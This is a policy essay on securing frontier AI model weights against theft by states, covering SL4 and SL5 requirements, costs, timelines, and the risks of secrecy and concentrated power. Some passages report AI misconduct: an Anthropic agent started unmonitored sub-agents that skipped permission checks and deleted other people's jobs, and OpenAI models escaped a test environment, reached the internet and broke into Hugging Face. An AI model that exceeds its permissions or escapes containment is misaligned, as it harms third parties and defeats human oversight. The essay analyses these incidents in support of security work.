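The calculation leaves out the consequences of getting caught. A government that values its access to American chips or markets might not want to be the first caught stealing a frontier model. The calculation is also of little use for predicting top-priority operations. An operation that costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the model is worth at least $2 billion to the state, so the case for expecting one still depends on how much the model would add to the state's power.

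### The known incidents

The public record contains several security failures at frontier developers. None of them is a confirmed attempt by a state to steal weights.

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of AI designs. The public learned of it in July 2024, according to ZeroHedge's *Ex Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI Completely Penetrated*, which cites the New York Times. The news raised fears of foreign espionage, particularly by China, but those fears don't establish that a state was responsible. The hacker read conversations, which can contain algorithmic insights but not the weights themselves. At least six months passed between the breach and its disclosure, which may be the most useful detail.

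The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had no known connection to a government and took no weights. Anthropic cut off their access quickly once it found out. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that it found out from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The quick response is reassuring, but the incident raises concern about Anthropic's ability to notice an intruder.

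Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the roughly 50,000 people who had access to its platforms for human feedback on its models' answers. The company conceded that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. A state can easily place somebody in such a job. That person could question a model and perhaps help to distil it, but would still be far from having access to the weights.

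Anthropic found another failure on the same platforms. For eleven months, a setting had switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the record of what those filters would have caught. According to The Next Web, the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. Although this was a failure of a safety filter rather than of weight security, it is relevant here because alerts meant to detect theft also work only if they are switched on.

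*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident inside the company that came closer to the sensitive systems. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs, which a spy would take care not to do. The agents weren't trying to steal anything, and the company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped them from skipping the permission checks. The monitoring that missed the agents was designed to review AI use, and Anthropic has separate security monitoring that might have caught someone copying the weights.

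### Why nobody has confirmed a theft

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. There are at least three possible explanations: states have not tried hard, they have tried and failed, or one has succeeded without the public finding out.

Some people in the industry have preferred the first explanation for a poor reason. Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI had studied the leading developers, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one of them was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the company's own had appeared. Harris heard this from an insider relaying someone else's conversation, so the details may be wrong. His colleague Jeremie Harris described a more general version of the same reasoning, that if China had stolen a model, it would have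 shown up in public rankings.

We could expect a stolen model to appear in public rankings if the thief wanted to sell it. An intelligence service that wanted to use it for hacking or code-breaking would have good reason to keep it out of them. Publicly known leaks are a misleading guide to state theft for the same reason. The public learned of the 2023 leak of Meta's model because somebody put it online, which a spy would not do.

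How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let $p$ be the chance of a successful theft that someone would have estimated before considering the silence, and let $d$ be the chance that such a theft would be public knowledge by now. Then

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$, the chance of a theft before considering the lack of public reports, is 30%. If the developer or a government would notice a theft half the time, and would have made it public by now in 30% of those cases, then $d$, the chance that a theft would be public by now, is 15%. The lack of reports then lowers the chance of theft only to about 27%. If noticing a theft and making it public were each 90% likely, $d$ would be 81% and the chance of theft would fall to less than 8%.

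The evidence suggests that $d$ is low. RAND's experts say most top-priority operations never become public. Anthropic needed an outside tip to find the contractors, and OpenAI's messaging breach took months to become public. A government that discovers a theft may also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found out. But American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, so they are sometimes willing to name culprits. Anthropic has also disclosed many embarrassing failures that it could have hidden, although it redacts some of what it reports.

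The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence against a successful theft. They have used thousands of false accounts to copy the answers of Anthropic's best models, which a company that had the weights would not need to do. Moonshot's K3, released in July, was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, which would be odd if Moonshot could have built it from a stolen Mythos. China also asked Anthropic in April to let it try Mythos, presumably because it didn't have the model yet.

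This makes it unlikely that China had stolen the best American models by the summer and shared them with its leading AI companies. A spy service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, since intelligence services often hide what they have even from other parts of their own government. The same evidence is of little use for judging Russia or other states, which have no comparable AI companies whose behaviour might reveal a theft.

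The lack of public reports of stolen weights is least informative about the newest models. If a state had stolen an internal model in October 2026, and the news took as long to come out as it did after the breach of OpenAI's messages, the public would not hear of it before April 2027.

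## What protection against states would cost and how soon it could be ready

Even if a state could probably steal a developer's weights, protecting them might cost more than anyone can afford. The cost depends heavily on the level of protection. SL4 is a very strict version of the kind of security familiar to large technology companies. SL5 requires designing data centres, chips, offices and hiring around protecting the weights, partly with technology that nobody sells yet.

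### What SL4 and SL5 demand

At SL4, a developer has to assume that the attacker has many zero-days, so the developer can't trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND wanted specialised hardware to enforce the limits there. It also wanted confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production.

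The fullest description of SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and draws on about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), has 43 controls in ten families, which adapt the American government's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A complete SL5 system would also need most of the controls that already apply to classified government networks.

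The table combines RAND's lists with the draft standard. Each level includes everything below it.

| Area | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on outgoing data | No outside connection for development, training or internal use |
| Hardware | Confidential computing; code audits for every device | Chips that hide the weights from the computer they sit in and resist physical tampering |
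| Staff | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Five tiers of vetting; two people for critical operations; protection for executives |
| Supply chain | Only approved programs may run | Software and hardware only from the developer itself or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Buildings | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Rooms shielded against radio leaks, with double-door entrances |
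| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

The draft standard puts one isolated zone inside another. The outer zone is a network with no link to the outside world, where staff and AI models do research. Inside it are "weight enclaves" for the systems that use the weights directly. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, and anything larger must travel on encrypted drives.

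The cap still works when every other defence has failed, but it also limits legitimate use. If a model takes up three terabytes and the developer wants its theft through this channel to take at least five years, the cap would be about 1.6 gigabytes a day. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 400 million tokens of output. A thousand researchers could each have 400,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for conversation but tight for anyone running many AI agents continuously. A million customers would each get 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

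RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such caps, with some expecting little effect on legitimate use and others expecting severe harm. Both could be right, because a cap that hardly affects a research group would make a public service unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only its answers, which would use less of the capacity the cap allows. But a thief might shrink the weights by storing the numbers less precisely, so the developer would have to set a lower cap.

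The draft therefore suits an internal model much better than a product. It is mainly meant to protect a developer that is close to automating AI research, when the model may be worth more inside the company than on sale. It leaves open how a developer could serve the public at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers one design, a purpose-built SL5 centre for running trained models. The centre would have strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and mathematically verified rules for communication between its parts.

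### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change software settings and move work onto an existing network, but not to build the site, influence the design of the chips or create a vetted workforce.

The rooms must meet an adapted version of the US government's rules for facilities that handle its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and shielding blocks radio signals that might reveal what the machines are doing. Adding this to a working data centre would be much harder than including it in the plans. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, concluded that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the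 only way to get it.

The chips take even longer because the manufacturer has to include the security features before it finalises the design. Thiergart and colleagues judged that current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attack.

The staffing rules may be the hardest to apply. Every place with access to the isolated network has to be inside a protected zone, where anyone below the highest of the five vetting tiers needs continuous escort by a member of that tier. But the draft describes the top tier as custodians of the weights, and some of RAND's experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights. If 500 researchers worked on the isolated network, the developer would need either hundreds of top-tier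 staff or an implausible number of escorts. A later version of the draft will probably have to separate permission to enter the zones from permission to handle the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, or whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its buildings. The draft requires screening all outside data for hidden attacks on the model, although nobody has a reliable way to detect them.

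### Money

In a proposal for a national sprint, Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars. He gave no total for the whole programme. The IFP (Institute for Progress), an American think tank, published the proposal, which would have the White House coordinate the work of several agencies over two to three years. The work falls into five areas:

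- **Software:** Government researchers would find flaws in the developers' code and build tools that rewrite it more safely.
- **Hardware:** The government would release some of its own anti-tampering technology and fund new secure components.
- **Staff:** Agencies would help to screen employees and protect them from threats.
- **Facilities:** A feasibility study would come first, then small pilot centres that can run models but not train them, and finally full-scale centres that the government owns and private partners help to operate.
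- **Shared services:** The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days and physical intrusion, and intelligence agencies would warn developers about threats.

Tens of billions of dollars is a large sum for one developer but a modest share of what the industry invests. According to IAPS, American companies were planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. If that came to $300 billion a year, secure facilities costing $30 billion would take a tenth of one year's investment.

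Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. This is much more alarming than Nevo's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Nevo's covers only buildings, and Ladish called his own guess poorly calibrated. Neither figure comes with a published calculation, so estimates of the financial cost could be off by a factor of several or more.

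### Slower research

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the direct expense matters less than the delay. He points out that restricting access to the weights stops some people from contributing, and that dividing up knowledge leaves fewer people to notice a mistake or suggest an idea. RAND's experts disagreed more about measures with these drawbacks than about any others at SL4 and SL5.

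The most relevant evidence so far comes from Anthropic, whose safety roadmap includes a project to build a mock research environment under extreme security. On 5 May 2026, the company wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the project's first phase from mid-May to the end of September to free staff for more ordinary security improvements.

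By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows and infrastructure under these conditions. Most of the effort went into running real workloads on the prototypes to find out how much the conditions would reduce productivity. It had also examined which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

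The update gives no figure for the lost productivity, which leaves open whether the loss is nearer 5% or 50%. It does show that the company now considers isolation practical for some of its work. This only partly resolves the doubt the company expressed in May, because running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing all the research that way. Researchers constantly bring in new code and data, and some study the weights directly.

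The prototypes also left out matching physical security, one of the slowest parts of the Task Force's plan. Measuring lost productivity first was reasonable, since a very large loss would make an expensive building useless. But while the work is limited to measurement, new data centres are being built without the shielding.

If AI agents do most of the research, a developer may lose far less by isolating it than it would today. It would matter less that human researchers have no phones, no internet and slow access to the weights. The draft standard lets models write and run experiments in confined parts of the isolated network without a full human review of the code.

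### Lost talent

Thiergart (2025) argued in a May 2025 talk (*Security*) that the government's usual methods would not work for AI companies because a very high share of their technical staff are not American citizens, security clearances take too long, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She expected the strict division of information typical of secret programmes to reduce productivity by a prohibitive amount.

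Her evidence was informal, from conversations with the companies, and nobody has published a survey of how many researchers would leave. The draft standard she later co-wrote avoids some of the problems she described. It replaces government clearances with private vetting and allows a protected office in a city such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to distant data centres. It still involves background checks, intensive monitoring, duties to report foreign contacts and, for the top tier, restrictions on later employment, all of which many researchers could avoid by joining a competitor.

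Lost staff also affect security, because someone who leaves for a less careful company takes algorithmic insights along.

### Lost ground to less careful rivals

Brundage gave the example of a measure that halves the speed of research, which he thought no company could afford on its own. If a developer is $L$ months ahead of a rival and security slows it by a fraction $d$, the lead disappears after

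$$\frac{L}{d}$$

months. A three-month lead would last only six months with a 50% slowdown, but two and a half years with a 10% slowdown. This is why the productivity figures from Anthropic's prototypes would be so useful. At 10%, a developer might well accept the cost for a few critical projects. At 50%, it would be giving up its place at the frontier.

A less secure rival also limits what the sacrifice achieves. Suppose one developer reaches SL5 while a competitor three months behind stays at SL3. A state that fails to steal the first developer's model can steal the competitor's instead, so the first developer's protection sets the state back by only three months. Once the competitor overtakes the first developer, the state can steal the most advanced model despite that protection.

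AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, concluded that strong security requires coordination between them. If all the leading American developers slowed down equally, none would lose ground to another, though they could still lose ground to Chinese companies. Coordination is difficult because outsiders can't easily verify a company's security, so each company will suspect the others of cutting corners.

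### The pessimist's argument

Some people doubt that any of this is worth attempting. Brundage calls them "security doomers", half in jest, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A top-priority state operation can try for years, through software, suppliers, buildings and people, and needs to succeed only once.
2. To block every route, a developer would have to cut its connections, distrust its suppliers and watch its staff constantly.
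3. AI research depends on rapid changes to code, open discussion and wide access to the models.
4. A developer that closed every route would therefore nearly stop working, and a less careful company would take its place.

History gives this argument considerable support. Ladish described how China stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors, although the American government had strong reasons to protect them. Brundage mentioned Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant that Israel and the United States sabotaged despite very serious precautions there.

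Brundage conceded that one company acting alone could not afford to protect everything, and he thought protecting most algorithmic insights would probably cost too much. But he replied that the weights are a much narrower target than a whole AI company. They occupy terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers, needs only its answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights in something like a vault, with a few narrow channels for questions and answers, and leave most other work comparatively open.

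He supported this with the example of the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some would be worth billions to a thief, and billions of people depend on them every day, yet their owners routinely protect them. This shows that something heavily used can also be well protected, but a frontier model is harder to protect than a key. The model runs across thousands of chips on software that engineers constantly revise, while a key is tiny and sits in a device that performs a few simple operations that rarely change.

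The size of the weights is a better argument. It also makes Natanz a weaker precedent, because the attackers there had to get a small program into the plant, while thieves of the weights would have to get terabytes out. A hardware cap on outgoing data doesn't depend on finding every flaw or identifying every spy, so the first two steps of the pessimist's argument are weaker for theft of the weights than for sabotage or leaked ideas. An insider with physical access could still carry out a drive, so the cap is of little use without guards, searches and a rule that two people must be present.

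Brundage is less convincing on cost. He wanted governments and companies to share the research, especially on confidential computing and on well-documented software that lets staff use a model without copying it. This could make protection much cheaper for everyone, as earlier security tools have become cheaper with use. But he had no estimate of the final price and acknowledged that nobody will know it without trying. His reply justifies research and pilot projects, but it doesn't establish that a developer could run at SL5 today without falling behind.

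### How soon it could be ready

The published estimates cover different things:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Developing and deploying the critical measures | About five years |
| Nevo | Nationally coordinated work towards SL5 | Two to three years |
| AI Lab Watch | Reaching SL5 without prohibitive expense | At least a couple of years |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Being able to switch on SL5 within six months | By 2028 or 2029 |
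| Anthropic, May 2026 | Isolated networks | Doubtful within one to two years |

SecurityWeek gave two examples of the work covered by RAND's five-year estimate: hardware that decrypts the weights only inside itself, and separate isolated networks for training and research. By that estimate, a developer that started in 2024 would finish in 2029, which fits the Task Force's target. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent, because Nevo led RAND's study and the Task Force adopted the study's definition of SL5. Ladish also took his five-year figure from RAND, and hoped that somebody would prove it wrong.

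No company appears to have seriously started work on protection against states in 2024. AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' safety policies and found that their plans reached only SL3 or SL4 and were not credible even at that level. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 once AI research was largely automated, but gave no details. OpenAI had not yet defined its highest security standard. Anthropic promised protection against states at a later stage but gave no specifics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for giving a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment instead of a measurable target.

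The situation has improved somewhat since then. Anthropic has published dated goals, including completing a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to the Task Force's draft, though contributing does not imply endorsement. Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor the draft commits a developer to reaching SL5 by a particular date.

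Anthropic also thinks it plausible that its models could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Task Force designed SL5 for this situation. If that date is right, SL5 will arrive one to three years too late for the first such models, even if the Task Force meets its target.

### What long lead times prove

Developers may have to start work on SL5 years before their models need it. People often overlook this when they argue that current models do not need SL5 and conclude that developers can leave it for later. If a developer will need protection at date $N$ and preparation takes $D$ years, it has to start by $N - D$. For a model that needs SL5 at the beginning of 2030, a three-year programme has to start at the beginning of 2027, and a five-year one should have started in 2025. AI Lab Watch held that strong security was not yet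 necessary, but that companies should already be working towards the ability to turn it on.

The argument applies best to work that is slow, useful for many possible models and hard for AI to speed up. Examples include agreeing requirements with chipmakers, adding shielding to data centres that are still being planned, testing isolated workflows and building a system for vetting staff. It applies less well to software, because AI may soon be able to rewrite and check large amounts of code much faster than people can. A developer that waits a year might therefore get the same result for far less money.

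RAND similarly recommended that developers generally complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. But it said a developer that needs several levels within a few years should identify the slowest measures and begin them in parallel. Anthropic's decision in May to put ordinary improvements first follows the general rule, but it is harder to defend under the exception because the company expected that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years.

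Secure data centres take a long time to build, which is a reason to start early but not a reason for developers to lock down the models they have now. A city can start work on a flood barrier years before the sea is high enough to need it, without evacuating anyone in the meantime. Advocates of moving a current model onto an isolated network, or withdrawing it from sale, have to show that stealing that particular model would do enough harm to justify the step.

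A long lead time is a reason to start early only if the dangerous model is reasonably likely to arrive, and how much to spend depends on a break-even calculation that includes that probability. It makes sense to start with design work and small pilots, which cost little compared with full-scale construction and can reveal that a plan won't work. Nevo likewise proposed running pilots before building the facilities that would cost tens of billions.

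A more serious objection is that developers may prepare for SL5 and then never use it. They will probably need it when slowing down would hurt them most, with models improving quickly and rivals close behind. AI Lab Watch noted that the companies' safety policies allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. Preparation therefore needs an agreed trigger for adopting SL5, such as a measured level of research automation, preferably one that applies to several developers at once.

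The trigger also has to come early, because even a well-prepared developer needs six months to switch. Models can change a great deal in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy test network, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A developer that waits for a finished model to pass a dangerous threshold would keep that model at the old level of security for six months. To avoid that, it could decide to switch based on forecasts before training ends, or keep a small secure centre ready for emergencies, one of the uses Nevo had in mind for the pilots.

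## Whether tighter protection leads to secrecy and concentrated power

The last premise of the case for protection is that protection does less harm than the theft it prevents. The harm from protection is $H$ in the inequality, and it falls mostly on people outside the company, unlike the price of a shielded building. Critics fear that developers who protect their models more tightly will also stop telling the public what the models can do and how the developers use them. Whether the critics are right depends on what a developer keeps secret.

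| Kind of secrecy | What the developer withholds | Do SL4 and SL5 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of weights | The file itself | Yes, this is their purpose |
| Secrecy about capabilities | What a model can do, or that it exists | No, though it may make an attack less likely |
| Secrecy about conduct | How the developer trains, tests, uses and guards its models, and what has gone wrong | Only for some details of the defences |

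A developer could reach SL5 and still publish every test result. The text of a hundred-page report takes up less than a megabyte. Even with the previous section's example cap of 1.6 gigabytes a day, a developer could send out more than a thousand such reports daily, while sending out the weights would take years at that rate.

Hiding a model's abilities has some security value, because a state can't plan to steal a model it has never heard of. That value is probably small against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, since an intelligence service that can place agents on the staff will presumably learn that the model exists. A developer also has good reason to hide the weak points in its defences, but this doesn't justify hiding an accident during testing or what it uses its models for.

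Training methods are harder to classify because they are both part of a developer's conduct and algorithmic insights that a rival can copy once they are published. RAND put insights on a separate scale, so protecting the weights at SL5 doesn't require a developer to hide its methods. A developer that fears foreign competition will often want to hide them anyway.

### Fewer people who can check

Outsiders such as customers, independent testers and journalists learn most of what they know about models by using them. They can't use internal models, which are the ones SL5 suits best. A developer could therefore run its most capable system for months with only its own staff watching. If the model misbehaved, or the company's public account of it became misleading, outsiders might not notice.

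Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public account can differ from a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

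METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

Outsiders also sometimes notice problems that a developer misses. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their usual refusals weakened. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion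 and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew which models were responsible.

Defenders of strong security can reply that it caused none of this, because the companies involved had not reached even SL4. Anthropic kept its latest model from a leading British AI safety institute in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), but RAND's scale did not require it to. Better security would even have helped in the Hugging Face case. The models got out through a flaw in software that fetches code from outside, and an isolated network would not have had that outside connection.

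This is a good reply to the claim that weight security creates secrecy, but it is less reassuring about what companies would do, because one that already prefers to disclose little would have security as a respectable reason to disclose even less.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In the clearest recent case, Anthropic gave METR internal access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 so that METR could estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR received training metrics, scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

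METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

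Security and commercial interest are hard to separate here, because the same facts would help competitors in San Francisco and Beijing. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons, White (2026) wrote for the company that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. The letter does not mention spies or stolen weights, but "other developers" include Chinese ones, and a foreign government can read a method printed in a public report without any spying.

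Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may also want redactions to avoid teaching others to go faster, a motive that is neither commercial nor about state attackers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, came close to this when he argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up. He also called the details commercially sensitive, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Brinsa. The redactions therefore most likely served both motives, though the company stated the commercial one more explicitly. SL5 would not have required the redactions, because none of the redacted evidence needed to contain the weights.

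METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, with a wide range, and attributed most of it to AI, but outsiders can't examine some of the evidence it used to weigh other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown a competitor where to spend its effort and everyone else whether the acceleration was about to stop.

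Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing only a verdict isn't enough. Cotra wrote that publishing the evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work, independent scientists form their own views, and the public judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

That last benefit is particularly relevant to METR, because some people doubt its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A sceptic could test this charge by checking whether METR had interpreted the evidence too generously, but most of the important evidence is missing. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

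Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. This is a fair defence if the alternative was no access. But heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risk from AI agents inside their own operations, and METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. That study presumably contained less that would help a competitor train a better model.

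### A few people with sole control

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse or warn others. A leader with thousands of copies of a very capable model might need far fewer people. If the model runs in a sealed facility with a few dozen staff, outsiders may not find out what its owners use it for.

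RAND's security levels do not address this danger, because they rate protection against outsiders and disloyal employees. A chief executive who orders staff to use the model for an illegal purpose is an authorised user. The facility would keep its SL5 rating because the weights never leave the building.

The fewer people who know about a serious abuse, the less likely it is that anyone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. If 30 know, it is about 26%. Real colleagues influence each other, which changes these figures but not the direction of the effect.

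A developer can limit who can copy the weights without limiting who knows what the model is doing. For example, 30 people could handle the weights while 500 could read the record of the model's tasks. Some SL5 measures also make abuse harder. A rule that two people must approve critical operations stops a lone executive from taking a copy, and integrity checks make it harder to secretly alter the model so that it obeys one person.

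Weak security is also a poor way to spread power, because whoever is best at stealing gets the model, and that is more likely to be a large intelligence service than the public.

Security does not by itself give one company a monopoly. If several developers are within a few months of each other and all protect their weights, none of them has sole control. The danger of sole control grows if one developer pulls far ahead, or if a government gathers many companies' models in centres it owns. Nevo's proposal for government-owned facilities would therefore need rules about who may give orders to the models and someone outside the chain of command to check the records, neither of which is part of a security level.

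### Whether secure weights quicken the race

A developer gains more from being ahead if nobody can steal its lead. Let $v$ be the value of one extra month of lead and $p$ the chance that a rival steals the weights and wipes the lead out. The extra month is then worth

$$(1 - p)\,v$$

If better security cuts $p$ from 60% to 10%, the value rises from $0.4v$ to $0.9v$, which more than doubles the developer's incentive to spend on going faster. A rival government that can no longer count on theft may also spend more on its own programme, which would accelerate the race further.

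Advocates of security counter that a developer might not pause to fix a safety problem if it knows a rival could steal its weights. Suppose the developer is six months ahead and the pause would last three months. With secure weights, it resumes with a three-month lead. If the weights are stolen as the pause begins, a rival that needs one month to set up the copy could catch up after that month and be two months ahead by the end of the pause, if it can build on the model as fast as the owner could. The theft also speeds up the rival's own research by giving it a better model.

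Which effect is larger depends on whether a developer uses its lead to buy time or tries to extend it. There is some evidence of developers buying time. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". But even a sincere call to slow down doesn't show what a company will do once a competitor is close. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, saw Anthropic's reasons for the redactions as more cause to worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

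Security helps most when developers have agreed to slow down together. Such an agreement achieves little if a state that hasn't joined can steal the newest model and keep developing it. But members must also be able to check that the others are complying, which requires knowing something about each other's conduct. If companies secured their weights but kept their conduct secret, each would have a stronger reason to race and no way to see whether its competitors were racing.

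### Limits on open models and open research

Protecting one model's weights doesn't logically require keeping other models closed, but anyone who favours SL5 for a model has a reason to oppose the open release of an equally dangerous one. If an ability is so dangerous that a developer should spend billions to keep it from a hostile state, another company could make that spending pointless by publishing a model with the same ability. This argument doesn't apply to weaker open-weight models, and the best open-weight models are still months behind the frontier in hacking.

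In the US dispute over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most advanced models, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* opposes restrictions. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article argues that if American companies stopped releasing weights, universities, start-ups and governments that can't train their own models would build on Chinese ones, and China would gain influence over technical standards.

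Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence, and the article concedes that they don't automatically lead to products or revenue. Its argument is strongest against a broad ban. A university that adapts a model to a local language rarely needs one that can take over a hardened network, so the United States would lose much less influence if a rule covered only the most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's own proposals are closer to such a rule. Mishcon de Reya corrects reports that the company wanted to ban open-weight models. It asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The law firm found the underlying worry about hacking credible but raised several objections:

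- Large companies can bear the cost of testing more easily than small teams, so the rules might entrench them. Anthropic would exempt smaller developers, which Mishcon de Reya called the right structure, provided that AI companies don't set the thresholds alone.
- Closed weights do little to stop anyone who can train a comparable model or steal one.
- Restrictions can hurt defenders. The people defending Hugging Face had to work with commercial models that limited exactly the hacking skills they needed.

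The point about theft is correct, but it supports weight security as much as it undermines limits on open release. If states can steal closed models, keeping a model closed denies it to them only when the developer also protects it well. The firm concludes more broadly that defenders should build systems that stay secure even when attackers have the best tools. Few would disagree with that as a long-term aim, but defenders still need the extra months to prepare that closed weights may give them.

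Tighter protection also puts open research at risk. Cotra observes that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and reports, because sharing details privately with competitors is awkward and legally difficult. If a company stopped publishing its methods to keep them from China, its competitors would also no longer learn how it monitors its models. It could try to publish only the safety methods, but some techniques make a model both safer and more capable.

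### Letting outsiders into an SL5 facility

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is generous because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic, according to Gyges, can revoke whatever authority METR has.

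Evaluators could do much of their work inside an SL5 facility. For the acceleration study, METR used records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Evaluators could read such records in a protected room without access to the weights.

The draft SL5 standard would make it harder for evaluators to test a model. Nobody may program interactively in the enclaves that hold the weights, so evaluators would have to submit their tests as approved code and wait for the results. Studying the weights directly would be even harder. Evaluators would also need vetting and, in many areas, an escort. This would let a company delay or exclude a critic on security grounds unless somebody else decided who got access.

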